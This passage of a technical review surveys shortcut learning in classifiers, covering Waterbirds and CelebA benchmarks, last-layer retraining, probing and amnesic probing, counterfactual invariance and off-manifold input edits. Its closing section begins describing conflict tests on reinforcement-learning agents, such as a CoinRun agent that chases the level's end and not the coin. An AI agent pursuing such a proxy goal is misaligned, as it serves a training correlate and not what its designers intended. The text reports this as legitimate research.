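| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which uses the original photographs of ImageNet-9, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the last one. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check on their method. Its spurious attribute, whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, is too hard to detect to be a useful shortcut, so the benchmark should fail.

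The case against MultiNLI is weaker. *K* depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that values from BERT and ResNet-50 are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the set, so MultiNLI's agreement score must depend mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks.

*K* helps explain why Waterbirds and NICO++ give conflicting results. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, which means that discouraging the shortcut made its worst group harder to classify. A method that removes shortcuts may not help much on such a benchmark.

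Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. In their test, the method chosen this way beat the one with the best average across all benchmarks on six of eight datasets, usually by about 2 points or less. Calculating *K* still requires group labels. They also argue against using CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels come from outside annotators and could harm people whom those labels don't fit.

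### Wrong labels and changes within a group

Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". When they corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Many of the methods compared on Waterbirds differ by less than these 3.5 points. Qiao and colleagues also dispute a background label, for a waterbird on a background that mixes land and water, and argue that the image belongs in the rare group of waterbirds on land.

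Jo and colleagues also tested what happens when the images within a rare group change, a case that the guarantee from worst-group accuracy does not cover. In one version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses and all of those in the test data did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. PDE, the best method on the original data, fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. Blond men with glasses may be harder for any model to classify, so the change between training and test data might not explain the whole drop.

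A similar change to Waterbirds lowered performance much less. The waterbirds shown on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing, yet group DRO still scored 91.7%, about 2 points below its score on the corrected original.

Jo and colleagues' own method assumes that a small group's training examples may not be typical of the group. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that most increases the loss, and it allows larger shifts for smaller groups. It scored 72.1% on the altered CelebA data, well above the other methods but 18 points below its score on the original data.

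### Large pretrained models

Pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem, since the ResNet-50 and BERT models in these experiments had already been trained on large collections of images or text. Models trained on both images and text can have the same problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that such models often learn to rely on the background when fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

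Researchers can also test large vision-language models on Waterbirds without training them on it, so the models don't learn from the benchmark's 95% correlation. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several such models whether each image contained a waterbird. All of them did significantly better with some backgrounds than with others, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations learned elsewhere. But the paper also warns that the artificial look of the pasted images may itself confuse models.

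A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds can learn to classify the three mislabeled species as waterbirds, but a model that could already identify those species has its correct answers marked wrong. This makes the worst-group accuracy that Roder and Schweighofer measured for Qwen3-VL-Thinking hard to compare with the ResNet-50 scores. A clearer test for such models would put each bird on both kinds of background and count how often the answer changes, which would not depend on the labels.

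## Classifiers that use a shortcut but still encode the intended feature

DFR and SELF, two methods that do especially well on Waterbirds, retrain only a network's last layer. This can work only if the earlier layers already encode information about the bird. So a network can evidently fail on conflict inputs even when it encodes the intended feature.

### Two features and a linear last layer

A typical classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is every layer except the last, turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The last layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers. With two classes, one score is enough:

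score = *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the class.

Suppose an extractor for Waterbirds produces two numbers. The first, *x*₁, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, plus noise with variance 1. The second, *x*₂, is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, with no noise. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

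The best last layer for such data adds up the evidence from the two features, measured in log odds. The bird feature contributes 2*x*₁. The background contributes *x*₂ times the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, which is 2.94. With *b* = 0, this gives

score = 2*x*₁ + 2.94*x*₂.

For a waterbird on land, *x*₂ is −1, so the score is positive only if *x*₁ is above 1.47. Since *x*₁ averages 1 for waterbirds and has a standard deviation of 1, this happens 32% of the time.

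If we now freeze the extractor and fit new weights on images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, the background no longer helps predict the label, so its weight falls to zero.

| Images used to fit the last layer | Weights on bird and background | Accuracy, features agree | Accuracy, features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 2.94 | 99% | 32% |
| Balanced | 2 and 0 | 84% | 84% |

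Both rows use the same extractor. Nobody could tell from the 32% alone that the network contained a feature good enough for 84%. The new weights also reduce accuracy on images like the original ones from 96% to 84%.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this on real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels. It then discards the last layer, freezes everything else and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on data with the same number of examples from each group.

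The researchers built the balanced data from each benchmark's validation set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds, this left about 500 images for fitting the weights on 2,048 features, so they added a penalty that pushes the weights on unhelpful features to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random samples and averaged the weights.

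The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

These worst-group scores are about as good as group DRO's, except on MultiNLI, even though DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. DFR uses those labels both to fit weights and to choose settings.

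There were far too few balanced Waterbirds images for the network to learn the features from them. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on these images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. This suggests that the balanced images only changed how the network weighed what it had already learned about birds.

They also tested a network without changing any of its weights. After ordinary training on a version of Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds against gray backgrounds. The network's score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-feature example.

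The same thing happened when the background was the correct label and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. So a general preference for backgrounds does not fully explain the network's errors on Waterbirds.

The new last layer works best when fitted on images the extractor has not trained on. Reusing training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The extractor had already adapted to the few training images from the rare groups, so their features differed from those of new images from the same groups.

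### Training without the rare groups

Kirichenko and colleagues then removed the rare groups from the extractor's training data, which left no birds on the wrong background in Waterbirds and no blond men in CelebA. They still used examples from these groups to fit the new last layer.

| Benchmark | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
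| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |

An extractor can therefore supply the intended feature without having trained on examples from the rare groups. It may have learned that feature from ImageNet, which has many photographs of birds and which all these networks had already trained on. When the researchers fitted a last layer to the ImageNet features, with no further training of the extractor, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.7%, so training on birds that always matched their backgrounds may have added almost nothing.

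On CelebA, the ImageNet features gave only 73.1%, so the extractor did learn something useful about hair from the celebrity photographs. But gender is not a perfect shortcut even without the blond men, because the data includes women with and without blond hair, and a network can't tell them apart by gender. So neither benchmark shows that a network will learn the intended feature from data in which a shortcut always works.

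Pretraining also matters when the training data include the rare groups. Kirichenko and colleagues trained models from random weights on the full training data, then fitted a new last layer. The models reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% on CelebA. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is probably too few to learn good features for birds without pretraining.

### When the intended feature is noisy

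A network may learn the intended feature poorly if that feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the shortcut does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyze this in a linear model. The label equals the intended signal plus noise with variance *v*₁, for instance from labeling errors. The shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance *v*₂. The weights that minimize the average squared error in training are

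weight on the intended signal = *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

weight on the shortcut = *v*₁ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂).

If *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If *v*₁ = 4 and *v*₂ = 1, they are 0.2 and 0.8.

This matters for refitting if the extractor has merged the two features into a single number, because a new last layer can then only scale that number. To restore the intended signal to full strength, it must multiply the number by 1.25 in the first case and by 5 in the second, which raises the weight on the shortcut to 0.25 and 4 respectively. Where the shortcut has stopped working, it contributes only noise, which adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to the average squared error in the first case and 4² × 1 = 16 in the second. A smaller multiplier would reduce the noise but weaken the intended signal.

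Ye and colleagues checked the prediction on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 5% of the training images, by flipping some of the labels. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer twice, once before and once after training the whole network on Waterbirds. Without flipped labels, the training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful at 6%. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but did not turn into a loss. (These scores use two groups, defined by the shortcut alone, so they are not comparable with the four-group scores of Kirichenko and colleagues.)

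One remedy is to take some features from the pretrained network without using any labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training followed by training a new last layer. The pretrained network must therefore have had useful features that ordinary training weakened.

### When the shortcut is simple or strongly correlated

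In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used artificial data to control how hard each feature is to learn. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label is the product of ten of the entries, the shortcut is the product of four others, and the two agree in 90% of the examples. Networks take longer to learn products of more entries.

The network learned the intended feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with that feature. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which training time rose steeply. Even when the shortcut and the intended feature agreed on 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, because it had an unlimited supply of new examples. With a limited dataset, slower learning meant lower accuracy. Whether a network encodes the intended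 feature can therefore depend on how long it trained and how much data it had.

The neurons in these networks separated into two groups, one responding to the shortcut's entries and the other to the intended feature's. Fitting a new last layer helped mainly by lowering the weights on the shortcut group. This is more favorable than the situation in Ye and colleagues' model, because separate features can be reweighted independently. The nearly additive scores on Waterbirds suggest that the bird and background features are fairly separate there too.

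Qiu and colleagues also found that the network still encoded the shortcut after it learned the intended feature. So passing a conflict test doesn't show that a network has stopped encoding the shortcut. If someone later refitted the last layer on data in which the shortcut worked well, the network might start relying on it again.

### Which layers are responsible

If the extractor still encodes the intended feature, the last layer should cause much of the drop in performance. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the drop comes from each part of a network. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, with the linear last layer as the sixth. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and the others on skewed data, in which it nearly always does. They tested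 all the networks on clean data.

For example, they added a handwritten digit to the corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the digit matched the class in nearly every training image, the error of a ResNet-18 rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. They divided up this extra error in two ways:

- **Encoding the shortcut:** how much lower is the error if some blocks train on clean data, compared with a network trained entirely on skewed data?
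- **Forgetting the intended feature:** how much higher is the error if some blocks train on skewed data, compared with a network trained entirely on clean data?

The table shows how much each share grows as one block after another joins the group being measured, starting from the input.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
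| Encoding the shortcut | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Forgetting the intended feature | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

The network picks up the shortcut mostly in its middle blocks and loses the intended feature mostly at the end. The exact position depends on the data. On CelebA, about 60% of the encoding came from block 5.

Across the three datasets and four architectures, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. By Tsoy and Konstantinov's definition, this is also the share of the extra error that training only the last layer on clean data removes. That fits the success of last-layer retraining, but the other 12% to 33% of the extra error comes from the earlier layers and remains after the last layer is retrained.

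Yet neither effect is located in a single block. When the researchers tested the six blocks of the ResNet-18 one at a time, their shares added up to 144% for encoding and only 11% for forgetting. Several blocks can each weaken the shortcut if they train on clean data, so their contributions overlap. One block trained on skewed data does little harm if the other five train on clean data, presumably because they compensate for it. The last layer's share of the forgetting, 76.1% in the table, was only 0.3% when it was the only block trained on skewed data, so it does most of its damage when the earlier layers provide it with a strong shortcut.

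### Whether the network uses what it encodes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations to test whether they encode some feature. Hermann and colleagues trained probes to identify the shape in the shape-texture hybrids from the activations of networks that mostly classified images by texture.

| Network | Probe names the shape | Network's own answer matches the shape |
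|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 16.3% |

Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. The probes used the last convolutional stage, and their accuracy on shape declined in later layers. Both networks contained more information about shape than their answers reflected.

The probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much that information influenced the network's answers, because a probe has its own weights and can use numbers that the network's last layer doesn't use. If the last layer in the two-feature example had weights of 0 and 2.94, the network's answer would depend only on the background, but a probe could still identify the bird from *x*₁ with 84% accuracy. A new last layer fitted on balanced data is also a probe of this kind, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much the old last layer used the same features.

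Removal experiments test use more directly. Researchers erase a feature from the activations, run the rest of the network and see whether its answers change. In *amnesic probing*, a version developed for language models, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the activations. Its weights define a direction *u*.
2. Remove that direction by replacing each list of activations *a* with *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u* / (*u* · *u*).
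3. Repeat both steps until a new linear probe does no better than chance.
4. Pass the altered activations through the remaining layers and compare the network's answers with its original ones.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations, to see how much damage any removal does.

If erasing the feature changes the answers much more than erasing random directions, the network was probably using it. In the two-feature example with the original weights of 2 and 2.94, the results would be:

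| Activations | Accuracy, features agree | Accuracy, features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99% | 32% |
| Bird removed | 100% | 0% |
| Background removed | 84% | 84% |

This network gets most conflict inputs wrong, but it does use the bird, because removing the bird makes it get the rest wrong too. If the weights were 0 on the bird and 2.94 on the shortcut, removing the bird would change nothing.

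The probe must train on balanced data. If it learned to identify the bird from the original images, where the background predicts the bird, it would end up with the same weights as the classifier, and removing its direction would erase part of both features. Linear removal can also miss information that later layers extract nonlinearly, and the altered activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces.

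Hermann and colleagues did not remove shape from the activations, so their probes don't establish what role it played in the networks' answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a last layer could make more use of shape if trained on suitable data. They kept a ResNet-50's feature extractor and trained a new last layer on Stylized-ImageNet. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, well short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on those images. Either the original extractor captured too little usable information about shape, or a linear layer could not easily separate that information from texture.

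### What a failed conflict test means

A classifier that fails a conflict test may still represent the intended feature, even though its output did not follow that feature on the test inputs. Networks with identical scores can differ in whether they represent it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images made of two halves. The top half was always a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. The networks started from random weights, so they could not have learned the feature from earlier training on other images.

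When the two halves agreed in every training image, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The researchers then fitted a new last layer to each network on balanced data. They did the same with control networks trained only on the top halves, to see how much a new last layer can achieve when training never required the bottom half.

| Bottom half | Original last layer | New last layer | New last layer, control network |
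|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 0% | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 0% | Similar to the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 0% | Similar to the control | 61.4% |

The network for 7s and 9s had learned something about the bottom half that its answers did not show. The high accuracy for coats and dresses is not evidence that their network had done the same, because features learned from 0s and 1s work about as well. The network for cars and trucks had little usable information about the bottom half. A new last layer would repair the network for 7s and 9s, but the one for cars and trucks would need different training. A developer could not have distinguished these two cases from the conflict test alone.

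## What an edited input shows about cause, and when it is too unnatural to trust

Anyone with a trained model can run a small controlled experiment on it by changing something in an input and running the model on both versions. Any difference in the output must come from the edit, because nothing else differed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and it holds however strange the edited input looks. (If the model answers partly at random, it holds for the average over many runs.)

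When an edit changes a model's answer, it is hard to attribute the change to one feature, such as the background, because few edits change only one feature.

### Splitting the change into parts

Let *x* be the original input, *x′* the edited one and *f* the model's output. Imagine two inputs in between. In *x*₁, only the target feature has changed. In *x*₂, the edit's side changes are present too, but nothing looks unnatural yet. Then

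*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) = [*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*)] + [*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁)] + [*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*₂)].

The three brackets are the effects of the target feature, the side changes and the unnaturalness, such as the rough edges of a pasted object. The equation is always true, but researchers usually have only *x* and *x′*, so they can measure only the total. If the changes interact, the size of each part also depends on the order in which one adds them. (In Joshi and He's linear model, a nonzero spurious part of the edit vector is a side change.)

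Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, constructed a case in which the obvious attribution is wrong. They asked whether a reward model gives different scores to film reviews that start with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its first letter and nothing else. One review went through these versions:

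| Version | First letter | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o had corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing the first two rows suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The last two rows show that it has no effect, so the typos must account for the whole difference.

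An unchanged output can also mislead. Suppose a rewrite makes a review gloomier, which lowers the model's score by 2 points, and also corrects its typos, which raises the score by 2. The score stays the same, although the model responds to both changes.

How these errors distort a result depends on the type of test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. Background swaps are invariance tests, and most contrast-set edits are sensitivity tests. In an invariance test, side changes can make a model seem to use a shortcut it doesn't use. In a sensitivity test, they can make it seem to use the intended feature, because the test counts the new answer as correct whatever caused it.

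### An edited review is not the review someone would have written

Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shows how a model responds to that word in that review. But the edited review is not the one the buyer would have written if she had disliked the shoes, since she would probably have described what was wrong with them. Similarly, a real photograph of a polar bear on grass would have different shadows from an image made by pasting the bear onto grass, and perhaps muddy fur.

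Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a requirement in terms of what would have been written. Let *Z* be something that should not influence a prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a review's star rating. Let *X*(*z*) be the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed fixed, apart from what *Z* itself affects. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if, except in cases with zero probability,

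*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all *z* and *z′*.

An edit tests this only to the extent that the edited text resembles *X*(*z′*). If we replace the comedy actor Adam Sandler's name with Hugh Grant's, the rest of the review still describes a comedy, so a model could pass that test and depend on genre anyway.

Nobody can observe the same review under two genres, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that ordinary data can test. Those consequences depend on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

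With star ratings, the label comes first, because reviewers form an opinion and then write the text. Suppose 80% of romance reviews are positive, but only 40% of horror reviews are. A perfect classifier that ignores genre will match these percentages, so its answers will correlate with genre, as they should. The appropriate test compares reviews with the same true rating, where its answers should not depend on genre.

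With votes on whether a review is helpful, the text comes first and readers vote on it afterwards. Suppose a review's tone has no effect on the votes, but people who buy books both write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more readily. Positive reviews will then get more votes. Now take a model that ignores tone and predicts "helpful" whenever a review is detailed:

| | Positive reviews | Critical reviews |
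|---|---|---|
| Share that are detailed | 50% | 50% |
| Detailed reviews that readers vote helpful | 90% | 50% |
| Other reviews that readers vote helpful | 50% | 10% |
| Model predicts "helpful", all reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Model predicts "helpful", only reviews that readers voted helpful | 64% | 83% |

This model is invariant to tone, and it passes a comparison over all reviews. But it fails the comparison within one label, because a critical review that won votes is especially likely to be detailed. The within-label comparison, which suits star ratings, would therefore wrongly suggest that this model uses tone. It can be the right test again if the correlation comes from how someone selected the examples.

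Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, BERT predicted a product's category from its reviews. The category shapes the text, so the within-label condition applies. Penalizing violations of that condition made BERT less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while penalizing violations of the other made it more sensitive. On MultiNLI, where workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, only the within-label penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

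The direction of cause between text and label is sometimes debatable. As Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a writer's opinion may cause the text, but an annotator has to read the text before choosing a label.

Passing the right test still does not establish invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that such tests put no limit on how often a model's answer would change if someone changed *Z*. For example, a classifier could answer "positive" to horror reviews with an even number of words and to romance reviews with an odd number. If even and odd lengths are equally common for every genre and rating, it answers "positive" half the time in every group and passes both tests. Yet editing any review to change its genre but not its length would reverse the answer, revealing a dependence that does not show up in the group averages.

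Complete invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only parts of the input that *Z* does not influence. If genre influences everything in a review, an invariant predictor has to give every review the same answer. Veitch and colleagues describe a milder case, in which enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews that are more helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that extra detail.

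### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that, in a test of language understanding, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means

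*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

Real datasets depart from this because the people who write them have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a probability *r* of discarding an example when a certain word appears with a certain label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the other label's share is 1/(2 − *r*), or two-thirds if *r* is one-half. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but it makes smaller biases detectable. To be three standard errors above one-half, a label's share has to reach 65% with 100 occurrences of a word, but only 51.5% with 10,000.

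In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found significant correlations with labels even for words like "for", "to" and "near". They then gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly associated with that label than for those least associated with it. These inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

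Their analysis also implies that, under strong assumptions, the edits in a contrast set remove single-word correlations if they reverse the label about half the time, whichever words they change. The expert edits of BoolQ came fairly close to this, and most of the correlations were no longer detectable in the edited questions. On IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals.

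Eisenstein replies that words can correlate with a label for quite different reasons. Suppose "the pizza was amazing" comes from a dataset in which reviewers usually like pizza and dislike sushi. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the opinion the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A population that dislikes pizza is also easier to imagine than one that uses "amazing" as an insult.

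Conversely, a word can matter without being correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of these four phrases:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | Positive | Negative |
| "isn't" | Negative | Positive |

No single word predicts the label, but changing any one word reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations to worry about are those where a feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label. Finding these takes knowledge of the task, because the correlations alone don't identify them.

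Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing every single-word correlation is neither sufficient nor desirable. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, so each word appears once with each label. A model that memorized these pairs could still call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would only move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They also think models need defaults for when context is missing, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive gifts.

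Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why a changed answer after an edit does not always show that a model relies too heavily on the edited word. A director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, so changing the name should not change the model's answer. But in "The differential will not grow", the word "not" is necessary for the correct label, "contradiction", though it is not sufficient for that label in general. A good model should therefore change its answer when someone deletes "not". To test whether a model relies too heavily on "not", researchers have to keep it and change other words until a different label is correct, but those changes add new features that may cause other errors.

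The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews. For that purpose, a classifier can reasonably give the word some weight, but it should not follow the word when the context reverses its meaning.

### Off-manifold inputs

An *off-manifold input* is unlike anything the data-generating process would produce, and a model's behavior on it may be arbitrary. The name comes from picturing natural inputs as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels, for instance, look like static.

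An input can be rare without being off-manifold. A photograph of a polar bear on grass combines natural parts in an unusual way, but its light, edges and textures are still typical of photographs. If a model fails on it, the same failure could happen in use. A photograph with black squares over parts of the bear is off-manifold, because an ordinary camera would almost never produce an image with those statistics. Cut-and-paste images fall between the two.

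*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that blacking out pixels to remove a feature can add a new pattern as well as remove information. In its example, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, a model classified a picture of a flatworm with random patches masked as a crossword puzzle. A vision transformer either kept its original answer or gave one that suited the visible parts of the picture, so the amount of damage depends on the architecture.

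Hase and colleagues explain why such results can be uninformative even though the edit caused the change. Suppose someone trains two copies of BERT, from different random seeds, to classify single words as positive or negative, and measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder for missing text. Every word then becomes the same input, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Both copies give "good" a 90% probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 20% and the other gives it 80%. The importance of "good" is then 70 points in one copy and 10 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Both numbers are real effects of the edit, but they differ only because of the random seed.

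Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, then removed the same words from the test items in five ways to measure how much the method of removal matters. For BERT on film-review sentences, setting the removed words' representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the placeholder did. Averaging the model's predictions over likely replacement words might seem more natural, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words supplied misleading evidence.

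They then trained models on ordinary examples together with copies with most of their words removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 23 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary test items fell by an average of only 0.7 points. Because retraining produces a different model, it can help a developer who will use that model, but it does not explain the behavior of one already in use.

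### Ways to check an attribution

One remedy is an artifact-matched control, which compares two edited inputs with the same flaws. Examples are same-class background swaps and the grid lines that Burgert and colleagues drew over intact photographs. Reber and colleagues do something similar for text. As in the typo example, they rewrite a text, rewrite it back, and compare the two rewrites, so GPT-4o's corrections are present in both. As they added more typos to the reviews starting with a vowel, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from the correct value, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

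Double rewriting works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effects add to the target's effect without interacting with it. If a language model lengthens answers to make them more helpful and shortens them to make them less helpful, the method can't separate the effect of length from that of helpfulness. It also compares two machine-written texts, and a reward model might respond differently to the human originals.

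Naturally occurring conflict cases avoid the flaws of editing. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP models did significantly worse on the uncommon ones. Zaazou and Thomas use the same photographs because nobody has edited them. However, the common and uncommon sets show different individual animals and may differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a ptarmigan is white in winter and brown in summer, so photographs of ptarmigans on snow and on bare ground usually differ in the bird as well as the background.

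Natural and constructed conflict cases can give very different results. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where "entailment" is the wrong label.

| Model | HANS | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

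HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as some passive sentences, so models' low scores on it may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. The ordinary pairs may be too easy a test of the overlap shortcut, because other clues, such as a negation in the premise, can reveal the answer. A model's true reliance on word overlap could lie anywhere between the estimates from the two tests.

Researchers can also make the same change by several independent methods. For backgrounds, they can use the cutouts of ImageNet-9, the generated scenes of *Spawrious* (2023) and the natural photographs of CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests models on all three kinds of image. If a model fails on all of them, pasted edges are unlikely to be the reason. But agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. For example, two language models used to edit text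 might both tend to lengthen it. If the results disagree, the method matters, but researchers still don't know which result to believe. Removing the background texture from the shape-texture hybrids raises shape bias, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also found. Neither version is a better measure of a model's "real" preference.

Finally, researchers can ask people whether they still recognize the edited input, as Kim and colleagues did for the hybrids. This catches edits that destroyed the cue or failed to change it. The input may still be unnatural for the model, since a person may easily recognize an animal behind black squares that cause a network to misclassify it.

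People also overlook unintended changes in edited inputs. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite one review to start with a vowel, it also turned the writer's girlfriend into an ex-girlfriend. They recommend checking the scores as well as reading the rewrites. A second rewrite that reverses the first should restore the original distribution of rewards. In one test on sentiment it did not, so the rewriting must have changed something else. But this check can miss an unintended change that the second rewrite also reverses, such as an answer that gets longer and then shorter again.

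## Conflict tests applied to reinforcement-learning agents

A conflict test for an agent uses an environment instead of an image or a sentence. Researchers take something that always accompanied the reward in training, separate it from the reward, and see which of the two the agent pursues. They also need to check that the agent still acts competently, because they can't infer its goal from its behavior if it gets stuck.

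### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran four such experiments with games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. A *level* is one version of a game's environment, such as a particular maze and arrangement of objects.

| Experiment | What coincided in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end of the level | The coin was in a random place | Usually ran to the end |
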